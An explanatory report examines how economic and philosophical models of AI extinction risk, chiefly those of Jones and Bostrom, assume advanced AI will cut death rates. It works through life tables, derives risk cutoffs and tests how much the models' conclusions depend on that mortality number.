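# How Much Mortality Reduction AI Risk Models Assume Advanced AI Will Deliver

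## What is a mortality assumption, and why do AI risk models need one?

Advanced artificial intelligence might make people richer and healthier, and some researchers think it might also kill everyone. A few economists and philosophers have built mathematical models that weigh both possibilities and calculate how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits. These models represent health with a death rate, the rate at which people will die once the AI has arrived and proved safe. The mortality assumption is that rate together with the present-day rate it replaces. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) considers a case in which AI halves the death rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) supposes that AI far more capable than humans could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy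 20-year-old. The models' recommendations depend heavily on the mortality assumption.

### Death rates and survival

A death rate, or mortality hazard, is the chance that someone alive at the start of a year will die before it ends. It varies greatly with age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives a chance of about 0.07 percent, or one in 1,400, for a 20-year-old and 0.39 percent for a 50-year-old. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) gives 4,264 deaths per 100,000 people aged 75 to 84, and 13,834 per 100,000 at 85 and over, close to one person in seven. The average for the whole population was about 0.9 percent, based on 3,072,666 deaths and a population of some 340 million, which is calculated from the deaths and rates in each age group.

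Combining a year's death rates across all ages gives a survival curve, the share of a group still alive at each age. Arias and colleagues start with 100,000 imaginary newborns and apply the 2024 death rates at each age. After one year 99,447 remain; 93,763 reach 50, 84,133 reach 65, 58,997 reach 80 and 2,116 reach 100. The curve stays nearly flat until about 50 and then drops. Dividing the number alive at a later age by the number alive at an earlier one gives the chance of surviving from the earlier age to the later. Since 98,950 of the group reach 20 and 43,776 reach 85, a 20-year-old has a 44.2 percent chance of living to 85 at these rates.

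### Average lifespans and the longest one

Life expectancy is the average length of life that a set of death rates implies. The 100,000 imaginary Americans live a total of 7,897,103 years, or an average of 79.0 years each. This is a period life expectancy, because it applies the death rates of a single year, 2024, to every age. A baby born in 2024 will turn 65 in 2089 and face the death rates of that year instead.

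Cohort life expectancy is based on the death rates a birth group actually faces as it ages. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives the example of someone aged 65 in 2020. The period figure uses the 2020 death rates for ages 65, 66 and 67, while the cohort figure uses the 2021 rate for age 66 and the 2022 rate for age 67. When death rates are falling, the cohort figure is higher. France had a period life expectancy of 57 years in 1930, yet people born there that year lived 69 years on average, according to Our World in Data's *On average, people have lived much longer than the period life expectancy*. For people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, ONS puts the gap at 8 to 10 years. A cohort figure for people who are still alive depends on projected death rates, so it always involves some guesswork.

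Maximum lifespan, unlike life expectancy, is the age that the longest-lived individuals reach. The record belongs to Jeanne Calment, who was born in 1875 and died in 1997 at 122 years and 164 days. French women born in the 19th century had a life expectancy of only 40 to 50 years (Atwal, *Oldest person ever*). The mathematician Nikolay Zak claimed that the woman who died in 1997 was really Calment's daughter, but the University of Geneva's *Jeanne Calment was indeed the oldest human being* describes historical and epidemiological evidence against this. Life expectancy can rise by decades while maximum lifespan stays the same, for instance when fewer infants die. At 2024 death rates, an American who reaches 100 can expect to live only another 2.2 years.

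### The constant death rate

Simple models often assume that the risk of dying is the same at every age. Life expectancy then equals one divided by the death rate. If the rate is 1 percent a year, a person who can expect to live L years lives through this year and then has a 99 percent chance of still having L years to expect, because being a year older makes no difference. So L = 1 + 0.99L, which gives L = 100. (This counts the year of death as a full year, which adds about half a year. The models avoid this by treating time as continuous.) A rate of 0.5 percent gives 200 years, and a rate of 0.07 percent gives about 1,400, which is Bostrom's figure.

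A constant mortality rate is convenient, but no human population has one. The table compares the survival curve of Arias and colleagues with a constant rate of 1 percent.

| Age | Alive out of 100, US rates of 2024 | Further years expected, US rates of 2024 | Alive out of 100, constant 1 percent | Further years expected, constant 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.0 | 59.7 | 81.8 | 100 |
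| 50 | 93.8 | 32.0 | 60.5 | 100 |
| 65 | 84.1 | 19.7 | 52.0 | 100 |
| 80 | 59.0 | 9.4 | 44.8 | 100 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 36.6 | 100 |

Under the constant rate, nearly half the group dies before 65, while more than a third live past 100 and 13 percent live past 200. The constant rate also gives the wrong average lifespan, since a life expectancy of 79 years corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.27 percent. The average US death rate, 0.9 percent, is lower because many Americans have not yet reached the ages at which most people die.

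### The gamble and the risk cutoff

Jones's model has a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's wellbeing, including that of people born later, and picks the option with the higher expected total. One option is a world without the AI, where incomes grow at their usual pace and people die at the usual rate. The other is a world with the AI. With some probability, every human dies as soon as the AI comes into use. Otherwise the economy grows much faster, and death rates may fall as well.

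The risk cutoff is the highest one-time probability of extinction at which using the AI is still optimal in the model. Suppose the world without AI is worth 100 and the world with successful AI is worth 125. The cutoff is then 20 percent, since an 80 percent chance of 125 is worth 100. The cutoff doesn't measure how dangerous AI is, so anyone using the model needs a separate estimate of the danger to check against it.

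Bostrom's simplest model has the same structure but counts only the remaining years of life of people alive today. He compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once but offers many more years if it succeeds, while the untreated disease is sure to be fatal. In his most modest case, success raises the average remaining life from 40 years to 60. The cutoff for acceptable risk is then one in three, because a two-thirds chance of 60 years gives an expected 40 years.

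Both authors also consider discounting, which means giving wellbeing less weight the further in the future it is. Bostrom separates this impatience from the risk of dying before a later benefit arrives, which the death rate already accounts for. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a good year 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter as much as a good year now.

Discounting matters a great deal for long lives because the extra years all come late. If AI halves a constant death rate of 1 percent and nothing else changes, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years, and the cutoff without discounting is 50 percent. With discounting, the value of a life at a constant death rate is one divided by the sum of the death rate and the discount rate. At a discount rate of 1 percent, close to what Jones uses, 100 expected years are therefore worth 50 undiscounted years and 200 are worth 67,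 so the cutoff drops to 25 percent. At a discount rate of 3 percent, it drops to 12.5 percent.

### Why longer life counts for more than wealth

Risk aversion, which Jones writes as the Greek letter gamma, describes how quickly extra consumption (spending on goods and services) loses its value as people get richer. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones observes that an extra thousand dollars is worth a lot to a poor person and less to a rich one. The higher gamma is, the faster that value falls. When gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, so there is no limit to how much wealth can add. When gamma is above 1, the wellbeing from a year of life has an upper limit, no matter how much a person consumes.

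Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, based on estimates of around $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years to go. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption, and he scales his model to match. With gamma at 2, a year of average American life scores 6 and the highest possible score is 7. Doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, and increasing consumption tenfold raises it to 6.9. With gamma at 3, the highest possible score is 6.5.

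When gamma is 2, unlimited wealth improves each year of life by a sixth at most. A longer life has no such limit, because each additional year adds its full score. A hundred years at 6 total 600, compared with 700 for a hundred years with infinite wealth and 1,200 for two hundred years with no extra wealth. The cutoffs are about 14 percent for the wealth and 50 percent for the years. This comparison leaves out discounting and the ordinary growth expected without AI. Jones's full model includes both, and with gamma at 2 and fast growth, halving the death rate raises its cutoff from about 5 percent to 29 percent. Anyone who thinks a third car matters less than another year of life, an example from The Incidental Economist's blog post on health spending, *Counterpoint*, already accepts the main step in this reasoning.

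The result depends on gamma being above 1. Economists mostly assume that it is at least 1, and Jones finds lower values unappealing because they imply that a planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. The same threshold appears in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models a planner facing an extinction risk that rises with consumption. If risk aversion is above 1, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. If it is 1 or lower, the planner tolerates far more, and faster growth raises that tolerance further.

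Jones's other reason is that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. From an individual's point of view, a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is as bad as a 1 percent chance of dying from illness, so a fall in ordinary mortality can directly offset some extinction risk. This is also where the model is most open to challenge, as Jones acknowledges, because his planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everybody dies. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left afterwards. If they are right, mortality gains still justify some extinction risk, but less than the model allows.

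A model that leaves out mortality implicitly assumes that AI changes no death rates. With gamma at 2 or 3, that assumption alone keeps the cutoff at a few percent.

### What to ask of the assumption

Jones assumes a 50 percent cut in mortality, while Bostrom assumes a fall from 2.5 percent a year (one divided by 40 years) to 0.07 percent, a cut of about 97 percent. These are very different assumptions about medicine. When the death rate is constant, each further halving doubles life expectancy, so most of the extra years from a large cut come from the last few halvings.

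The effect of a mortality reduction also depends on the ages at which it occurs, but a constant death rate doesn't vary with age. According to figures from Xu and colleagues, people aged 65 and over accounted for 76 percent of American deaths in 2024, and people under 25 for 2 percent. An AI that prevented every death before 25 would therefore barely change the total. Adult death rates rise roughly exponentially with age, a pattern known as Gompertz mortality, so most of any large gain would have to come from the oldest ages.

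In both models, the lower death rate applies as soon as the AI succeeds. If the new treatments instead took 30 years to arrive, then at 2024 death rates 95 percent of today's 20-year-olds would live to see them, and 63 percent of 50-year-olds, but only 12 percent of 65-year-olds. Such a delay especially reduces the estimated benefit in a model like Bostrom's, which counts only people alive today.

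Finally, an assumption needs a baseline, the path that death rates would follow without the AI in question. Jones assumes a constant 1 percent death rate without AI. Bostrom's simplest model holds remaining life at 40 years, although he also explores cases in which it rises without advanced AI. The French babies of 1930 outlived their period life expectancy by 12 years without any help from AI. If the baseline is held constant, the model counts improvements that ordinary medicine would have brought anyway, or that a weaker and safer AI could have delivered, as benefits of the gamble.

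## What numbers do the models use, and where do they come from?

Jones assumed AI would cut death rates by a round fraction, one half, and Bostrom assumed it would give everyone the death rate of young adults. Neither number comes from research on what AI could do for medicine. Several other recent models of AI risk include no fall in death rates.

### Halving the death rate

Jones's paper contains two models, and only the second includes a death rate. In the first, a fixed number of people have the same wellbeing every year unless AI wipes them out, and growth is AI's only benefit. The second adds births and deaths at constant rates. Without AI, 1 percent of people die each year and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays at 1 percent or falls to 0.5 percent. Jones calls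 the lower death rate "a large change" because it doubles life expectancy.

Jones argues that an AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year might also find cures for cancer and heart disease, and later writes that it "would surely create innovations that also reduce mortality." He mentions AI's current use in protein folding, drug discovery and evaluating images. These are reasons to expect death rates to fall, but they don't favour a fall of half over a fall of a tenth or nine tenths, and Jones cites no medical or demographic source for the size. He also assumes the same halving whether AI brings 10 percent growth or infinite consumption, although a society with unlimited resources could presumably do more for health than one that is only growing fast.

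Economic theory offers some support for the link between wealth and health. In a survey of earlier work, Bostrom describes a 2007 paper by Robert Hall and Jones, which argues that richer societies spend a growing share of their income on extending life. But people in Jones's model also get richer without AI. Their consumption grows 2 percent a year, or more than sevenfold in a century, yet their death rate stays at 1 percent. With AI, consumption grows that much in 20 years. If wealth and new technology are what reduce mortality, AI only makes the death rate fall some decades sooner, but Jones credits AI with the whole reduction, forever.

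The starting mortality rate of 1 percent has no source either. It is close to the US average, but it implies that people of any age, even 90, will live another 100 years on average. This conflicts with Jones's value of $250,000 for a year of life, which assumes that a 40-year-old has 40 years left.

Jones's planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each year, so a larger population also counts as a gain. Because the birth rate doesn't change, halving the death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year, and after a century it is about 65 percent larger than it would otherwise be. Jones raises this problem himself and responds with an example in which the number of births each year is fixed and everyone lives for the same number of years. Doubling the lifespan then doubles the population once, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would still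 accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent, so the result doesn't depend on endless population growth. But this planner would value twice as many births as much as lives twice as long, and most people who hope to live longer would not.

Jones published a version of the paper in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, with the mortality argument still central. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), he describes that paper's "surprising finding" that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

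Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, summarises and extends Jones's paper for effective altruists. He lists better medicine, the settlement of other planets and digital minds as ways AI could raise the number of people, so longer lives and additional lives again count alike. He keeps Jones's halving of mortality and starting life expectancy of 100 years without new evidence. A footnote gives a formula for the cutoff at any multiple of life expectancy. The cutoff is 25 percent if AI doubles life expectancy and also brings unlimited wealth.

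### The death rate of a healthy 20-year-old

Bostrom starts from 40 remaining years of life, which he gets by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from its life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. This slightly underestimates the years left, because people who have reached a given age have already survived the risks of earlier ages. At 2024 US death rates, a 50-year-old can expect to live another 32 years, while subtracting 50 from the life expectancy of 79 gives 29. A three-year difference is tiny compared with a gain of more than a thousand years.

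He bases the death rate after superintelligence on healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, of whom 0.05 to 0.08 percent die each year. He assumes a constant rate of 0.07 percent for life and divides one by 0.0007 to get a remaining life expectancy of 1,429 years, or roughly 1,400. The ends of the range would give 2,000 and 1,250. He cites US life tables for the death rate, and the 2024 tables show about 0.07 percent for all Americans aged 20, healthy or not. But life tables only record how rarely young adults die, which is not evidence that medicine could give a 70-year-old the same rate.

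The assumption requires more than an end to ageing. If a treatment froze everyone's death rate at the 2024 US level for their current age, a 50-year-old could expect about 256 more years, but the average person aged 75 to 84 could expect only 23, and the average person aged 85 or over only 7. Giving all of them an expected 1,400 more years would mean cutting the death rate by 82 percent at age 50 and by 99.5 percent at 85 and over, while leaving it unchanged at 20. Bostrom therefore writes of rejuvenation therapies that would restore the weak and sick to youthful vigour. If they worked as he supposes, 93 percent of people would still be alive after 100 years and half after about 990, whereas the longest life on record lasted 122 years.

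Bostrom nevertheless calls 1,400 years a conservative figure for a world in which rejuvenation works. Accidents and other external causes account for most deaths between ages 20 and 25, and he thinks superintelligence could reduce those as well, along with infectious disease and suicidal depression. He also leaves out more radical possibilities such as mind uploading (copying a person's mind onto a computer), which could extend lives much further with regular backups.

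He gives little support for the assumption that it would work. He argues that superintelligence would enormously speed up biology and medicine, and cites his own 2014 book, a 1999 work by Robert Freitas on medical nanotechnology, and a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He cites no laboratory or clinical results where he introduces the assumption.

Bostrom's modest case is a gain of only 20 years, which he suggests might happen if the processes of ageing "for some reason remain unaddressed." This gain corresponds to a death rate of 1.67 percent, a cut of one third. He doesn't derive the 20-year figure.

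Jones also assumes a lower present-day death rate than Bostrom, 1 percent a year compared with 2.5 percent. Bostrom's rate gives about the right number of remaining years of life but far too many deaths. In a world of some 8 billion people it implies 200 million deaths a year, while the 170,000 deaths a day that he reports come to 62 million. Jones's rate is close to the share of Americans who die each year, but it gives a 40-year-old 100 more years instead of 40. No constant rate can match both the number of deaths and the years people have left. Using 2.5 percent to estimate the deaths caused by a short delay to AI therefore overstates them about threefold, and using 1 percent overstates how long people would live without AI.

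### Models that leave mortality out

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, compares growth of 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover to growth of 5 to 40 percent with one. The only deaths in the model come from human extinction. The main formula adds up average wellbeing over time and does not depend on population size, so there is no loss when one person dies and a newborn takes their place, and a cure for cancer would count only if it raised consumption. With risk aversion of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent, the model's planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent.

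Growiec and Prettner do discuss the possibility that AI could lower the risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, which they treat as equivalent to the fall in mortality that Jones assumes. They grant that this lower risk would favour building the AI whatever the other numbers were. But they think the effect would be small next to the danger from AI itself, because extinction from other causes is so unlikely. Natural dangers alone would leave humanity at least a few hundred thousand years, and nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten or a hundred.

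A death rate and an extinction rate are mathematically equivalent in that both act like a higher discount rate, but they differ greatly in size. Even if humanity could expect only another 3,000 years, its yearly extinction risk would be 0.03 percent, about a thirtieth of Jones's ordinary death rate. The rarity of extinction from other causes therefore does not justify ignoring deaths from illness. Growiec and Prettner also mention that much longer lives could push the discount rate towards zero, but leave this for later research.

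They reproduce the extinction-risk equation from *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell. In it, the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption and falls as society devotes more of its output to safety. The equation doesn't include ordinary deaths either.

Models of delay that leave out mortality make waiting look less harmful. Houlden extends Jones's work to a six-month pause for safety research, where the only harm from pausing is that faster growth starts later. In the cases he tries, the pause's effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.27 percent. By Bostrom's count, about 31 million people die in six months. Houlden's calculation includes none of these deaths, though AI might have prevented only some of them.

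*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) studies how a regulator could keep the monthly risk of an AI catastrophe under a ceiling without delaying development by more than a set time, which is a year in the main scenario. An AI company divides its computing power between improving its AI, safety research and serving customers, and the cost of caution is the value of the services that customers miss. One policy, doing the safety research first and then following the original development path a year late, costs 13 percent of the value of five years of services and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The model includes no mortality reduction from AI. Gan reports the cost and the risk separately and doesn't convert one into the other, so he has no cutoff that this omission could distort. But a reader who expects the AI to save lives would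 have to count the deaths it could have prevented during the delay as a loss on top of the 13 percent.

Jones's paper on safety spending also leaves mortality gains out of its main calculation, but with a different effect. It assumes companies will develop advanced AI and calculates how much society should spend on making it safer. People would lose the rest of their lives in a catastrophe, so longer lives after AI would justify spending more. Jones values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 years of consumption, and calls this conservative because it ignores any benefits from AI. At that value, the best spending level is 15.8 percent of GDP a year.

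When Jones varies his inputs at random, the value of life ranges from $5 million to $15 million, and the top of the range allows for some of AI's benefits, "such as longer lives". He doesn't translate this into a death rate. In another variation, he gives some weight to future generations, which raises the best level of safety spending to 29.5 percent. He notes that this has the same effect as tripling the value of life, so medical progress that made people's remaining lives three times as valuable would raise spending by the same amount. The prospect of longer lives is therefore a reason to accept more risk when deciding whether to build the AI, but also a reason to spend more on safety once that decision is made.

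### Illustrations and estimates

Jones's halving is an illustration. He writes that his models are meant to show the economic forces involved, and that an exact answer would depend on parameters "that we cannot precisely quantify". He describes the yearly extinction risks in his first model as "completely made up". He doesn't say this about the death rates in his second model, but he gives no more support for them. Houlden also uses the halving as an illustration, and cautions that such simple models are hard to apply to real decisions. Bostrom's 60-year case is an illustration too.

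Of these figures, only the 1,400 years comes with an argument for its size. Bostrom presents it as a cautious estimate of what successful superintelligence would achieve, so it applies only if rejuvenation is possible.

The table gives life expectancy as remaining years. The gain depends on the initial life expectancy as well as the size of the mortality cut. Jones's halving of mortality adds 100 years under his own assumptions, but would add 40 if applied to Bostrom's 40 remaining years. That is more than in Bostrom's modest case and far less than in his main one.

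| Model | Death rate before and after | Cut | Remaining years before and after | Years gained | When the gain arrives | Evidence cited for its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, halving case | 1% to 0.5% | 50% | 100 to 200 | 100 | As soon as AI is in use | None |
| Houlden, summary of Jones | 1% to 0.5% | 50% | 100 to 200 | 100 | As soon as AI is in use | Jones |
| Bostrom, main case | 2.5% to 0.07% | 97% | 40 to 1,400 | 1,360 | At launch | US life tables, for the death rate of young adults only |
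| Bostrom, modest case | 2.5% to 1.67% | 33% | 40 to 60 | 20 | At launch | None |
| *The Economics of p(doom)* | No individual deaths | None | Not modelled | 0 | Never | Not applicable |
| Jones, safety spending | No change in the main calculation | None | About 40, unchanged | 0 | Never | Not applicable |
| Gan | No individual deaths | None | Not modelled | 0 | Never | Not applicable |

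## How much do the verdicts depend on the mortality number?

The verdicts depend heavily on the mortality number. In Jones's model with risk aversion (gamma) of 2, each 10 percent cut in the death rate raises the risk cutoff by about 5 percentage points. Increasing economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year raises it by no more than that. In Bostrom's simplest rule, the cutoff equals the percentage cut in the death rate, so a 97 percent cut justifies a risk of extinction of up to 97 percent. Both results depend on treating one person's death and a share of extinction risk as interchangeable, which many people reject.

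### Deriving Jones's cutoff

With gamma at 2, Jones scores a year of life as 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average.

If consumption grows at a rate g, the 1/c part shrinks at the rate g. The population grows at the birth rate minus the death rate m, and the planner discounts future years. Jones assumes only that the discount rate is 1 percentage point higher than the birth rate, a difference written here as d. The weight of a future year in the planner's total therefore shrinks at the rate d + m, which is 2 percent a year without AI.

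Anything that starts at 1 and shrinks at a constant rate r adds up to 1/r over all time. The value of the future is therefore, per person alive today:

U = 7/(d + m) − 1/(d + m + g)

The first term is the value the future would have if everyone had unlimited wealth from the start, and the second is the value lost because they don't. Without AI, d and m are both 0.01 and g is 0.02, so U is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325. If AI succeeds and raises growth to 10 percent without changing the death rate, U is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7. If it also halves the death rate, U is 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458.0.

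Extinction scores zero, so using the AI is worthwhile if the chance of survival times the value of success is more than 325, the value of the future without the AI. The highest acceptable extinction risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent, without the mortality gain, and 1 − 325/458.0, or 29.0 percent, with it. The 325 is a first term of 350 minus a shortfall of 25. Growth can only reduce the shortfall, while a lower death rate increases the first term.

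With gamma at 3, a year of life scores 6.5 − 1/(2c²), and the formula becomes 6.5/(d + m) − 0.5/(d + m + 2g). The three values are then 316.7, 322.7 and 431.0, which give cutoffs of 1.9 and 26.5 percent. The table shows all the cutoffs, in percent, Jones reports from this model.

| Gamma | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, less discounting, same death rate | Infinite consumption, less discounting, death rate halved |
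|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 57.2 | 93.4 | 95.1 | 91.0 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 7.1 | 30.4 | 3.1 | 91.2 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 26.5 | 2.6 | 26.9 | 0.9 | 91.0 |

Without a mortality gain, the answer depends mostly on gamma. Jones's first model, which has no individual deaths, shows this. In that model, using AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. When gamma is 1, it is optimal to use AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and brings the total risk of extinction to one in three. When gamma is 2, it is optimal to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, it is optimal never to start, whatever gamma is.

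If AI halves the death rate, it hardly matters whether gamma is 2 or 3. The size of the economic boom hardly matters either, since the cutoff is 29.0 percent with fast growth and 30.4 percent with infinite consumption. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10 percent a year "would be just as good as a singularity". He added that his results are not predictions or recommendations.

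### Varying the size of the cut

Jones's tables include only two cases for mortality, no change and a halving, but the same formula gives the cutoff for any other reduction. If AI reduces the death rate by a quarter, from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, d + m is 0.0175 and U is 7/0.0175 − 1/0.1175 = 400 − 8.5 = 391.5. The cutoff is then 1 − 325/391.5, or 17.0 percent.

| Cut in the death rate | Life expectancy at the new rate | Cutoff, gamma 2 | Cutoff, gamma 3 |
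|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 105 years | 7.3% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 111 years | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| 25% | 133 years | 17.0% | 14.2% |
| 50% | 200 years | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| 75% | 400 years | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| 90% | 1,000 years | 48.2% | 46.2% |
| 100% | No natural limit | 53.0% | 51.1% |

The cutoff rises almost linearly, by about half a percentage point for each 1 percent cut in the death rate. The death rate makes up half of the 2 percent a year at which the planner's weight on the future shrinks, so cutting the death rate by a given percentage cuts that total by half that percentage. Mortality matters less when discounting is heavier. If d were 3 percent, the death rate would make up a quarter of the total, and halving it would raise the cutoff from 5.7 to only 17.8 percent. With d at 1 percent, even an AI that abolished death would justify a risk of at most 53 percent,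 because discounting limits how much the extra centuries can count.

Even small cuts in mortality matter. If AI reduced the death rate by 10 percent without raising growth, the cutoff would be 5.2 percent, slightly higher than for the jump to 10 percent growth alone. A model that omits this mortality gain therefore leaves out about as much benefit as one that omits the growth boom.

The formula also gives the smallest cut in the death rate that would justify the gamble for a given estimate of extinction risk. With gamma at 2 and fast growth, an estimate of 10 percent requires a cut of about 11 percent, and an estimate of 25 percent requires a cut of about 42 percent. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* finds a median of 25 percent in a chart of published risk estimates. At that estimate, halving the death rate justifies the gamble, but cutting it by a third does not. These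 figures assume a constant death rate. When death rates rise with age, the same cut adds far fewer years of life.

### A planner who barely discounts

Jones also considers a planner who cares more about the distant future, lowering d from 1 percent to −0.45 percent. If AI doesn't change the death rate, this planner is more cautious, because extinction would destroy a future the planner values more. With gamma at 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent.

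This is because the weight on future years now shrinks very slowly. It shrinks by 0.55 percent a year without AI (−0.45 plus 1) and by only 0.05 percent with AI (−0.45 plus 0.5). One divided by these rates gives about 182 years and 2,000 years, so success makes the future roughly eleven times as valuable, and a planner would accept a 91 percent risk to achieve it.

A negative d means the birth rate is higher than the discount rate. If the planner doesn't discount at all, the birth rate is 0.45 percent, and with a death rate of 1 percent the population shrinks by 0.55 percent a year until almost nobody is left. Halving the death rate slows the decline to 0.05 percent a year. On this reading, AI's main benefit is that it slows humanity's dying out, which is a much bigger benefit than longer lives.

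Jones's 91 percent cutoff depends heavily on the value chosen for d. The cutoff is 52 percent when d is zero, 84 percent when d is −0.4 percent, and 98 percent when d is −0.49 percent. At −0.5 percent, the value of success becomes infinite and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones's broader conclusion, that caring more about the future can make mortality gains more valuable, holds throughout this range.

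### Longer lives or more people

The birth and death rates enter Jones's formula only through their difference. Raising the birth rate by half a percentage point would therefore raise the cutoff exactly as much as halving the death rate. If people responded to longer lives by having fewer children, so that the population followed the same path as without AI, the cutoff would drop back to 4.9 percent, even though everyone would live twice as long.

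*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* replaces the two rates with a single rate of population growth, on the grounds that an AI able to double lifespans could surely change the birth rate too. If AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year, the acceptable risk is 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in Jones's version. The post then considers planners who value each additional person less than the one before. The acceptable risk is 36 percent if value grows logarithmically with population, and 8 percent if the value of additional people falls off more steeply. At today's population, the 8 percent figure barely changes with how fast AI makes the population grow.

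Jones responds to the worry about population growth by fixing the number of births each year, and he finds that doubling the lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. That is much lower than the 91 percent in his low-discounting case, so most of the gap comes from population growth or decline.

The example also leaves out discounting, which lowers the cutoff further. Suppose the number of births stays fixed at 1 percent of the initial population a year, just enough to replace deaths before AI. The planner's discount rate is then 2 percent. After AI halves the death rate, the population grows gradually, to 39 percent above its starting size after a century, and eventually doubles. With gamma at 2 and fast growth, the value of success is 411, and the cutoff is 1 − 325/411, or 21 percent. Endless population growth therefore accounts for about 8 of the 29 points in Jones's main result.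 Most of the rest comes from people living longer.

### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, which avoids the question of population size. Suppose a launch kills everyone with probability x and otherwise extends their average remaining life from 40 years to L years. Launching then raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × L is greater than 40, or equivalently when x is below 1 − 40/L. That cutoff is 97 percent if L is 1,400, 33 percent if L is 60, and 9 percent if L is 44.

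At a constant death rate, 40/L is the new death rate divided by the old one, so the cutoff equals the proportional cut in the death rate. Jones's fixed-birth example without discounting gives the same rule, although his planner counts future people and Bostrom's doesn't. Bostrom doesn't need rejuvenation to get a surprisingly high cutoff. Extending the average remaining life from 40 years to 80 gives a cutoff of 50 percent, and the next 1,320 years add only 47 percentage points.

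Bostrom also allows for life being better after superintelligence. If each year is twice as good, the cutoff for 60 years rises from 33 to 67 percent, and the cutoff for an AI that adds no years is 50 percent. Under Jones's assumptions with gamma at 2, wealth alone could never make a year twice as good, so the improvement would have to come from something else, such as better health.

Discounting at Bostrom's medium rate of 3 percent a year lowers the cutoff from 97 to 44 percent, because 40 remaining years are then worth 18.2 undiscounted years (one divided by 0.025 + 0.03) and 1,400 are worth 32.6. At every value of L, the cutoff falls to 45 percent of its undiscounted level, because the death rate of 2.5 percent is 45 percent of the combined death and discount rate of 5.5 percent. In Bostrom's tables, if safety research makes no progress and AI makes life longer but no better, the optimal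 choice without discounting is to launch at once even at a 95 percent risk. With 3 percent discounting, it is to launch at a 20 percent risk but never at 50 percent.

He also considers that extra years may be worth less to someone who already has many. Few people, he says, would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He represents this by raising the number of years, after discounting and any quality adjustment, to the power 0.74. He bases the figure on health economics estimates, which mostly range from 0.65 to 0.85. A doubled life is then worth 1.67 times as much, so a person would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40 percent chance of dying for a 60 percent chance of doubling their remaining life. A life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, although it is 35 times as long. It is hard to know whether the same power applies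 to lifespans that nobody has had.

The table applies these adjustments to four possible lifespans. None of the figures include any improvement in the quality of life.

| Remaining years after AI | Simple rule (equal to the cut in the death rate) | With 3% discounting | With diminishing value of years | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 9.1% | 4.1% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 15.2% | 25.9% | 11.4% |
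| 80 | 50.0% | 22.7% | 40.1% | 17.4% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 44.2% | 92.8% | 35.0% |

Even with both adjustments, the cutoff for 1,400 years is eleven times the cutoff for 44 years. Discounting reduces every cutoff by the same proportion, so it can't correct a mistaken estimate of what medicine will achieve. In Bostrom's tables, which allow for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the diminishing value of years has a modest effect. In one case, life after AI is twice as good, the discount rate is 3 percent, the initial risk is 50 percent and safety research reduces it by 1 percent a year. Adjusting for diminishing value changes the optimal choice in that case from launching immediately to waiting 4.4 years.

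### Is a death the same as a share of extinction?

Jones points out that for a person who cares only about their own survival, only the sum of the death rate and the extinction rate matters, however it splits between them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) builds a model on the same equivalence between death and extinction. It starts from a 1985 model by the economist Olivier Blanchard in which mortality alone gives people a reason to discount the future at a constant rate, and notes that Graciela Chichilnisky derived the same kind of discounting from extinction risk in 2000.

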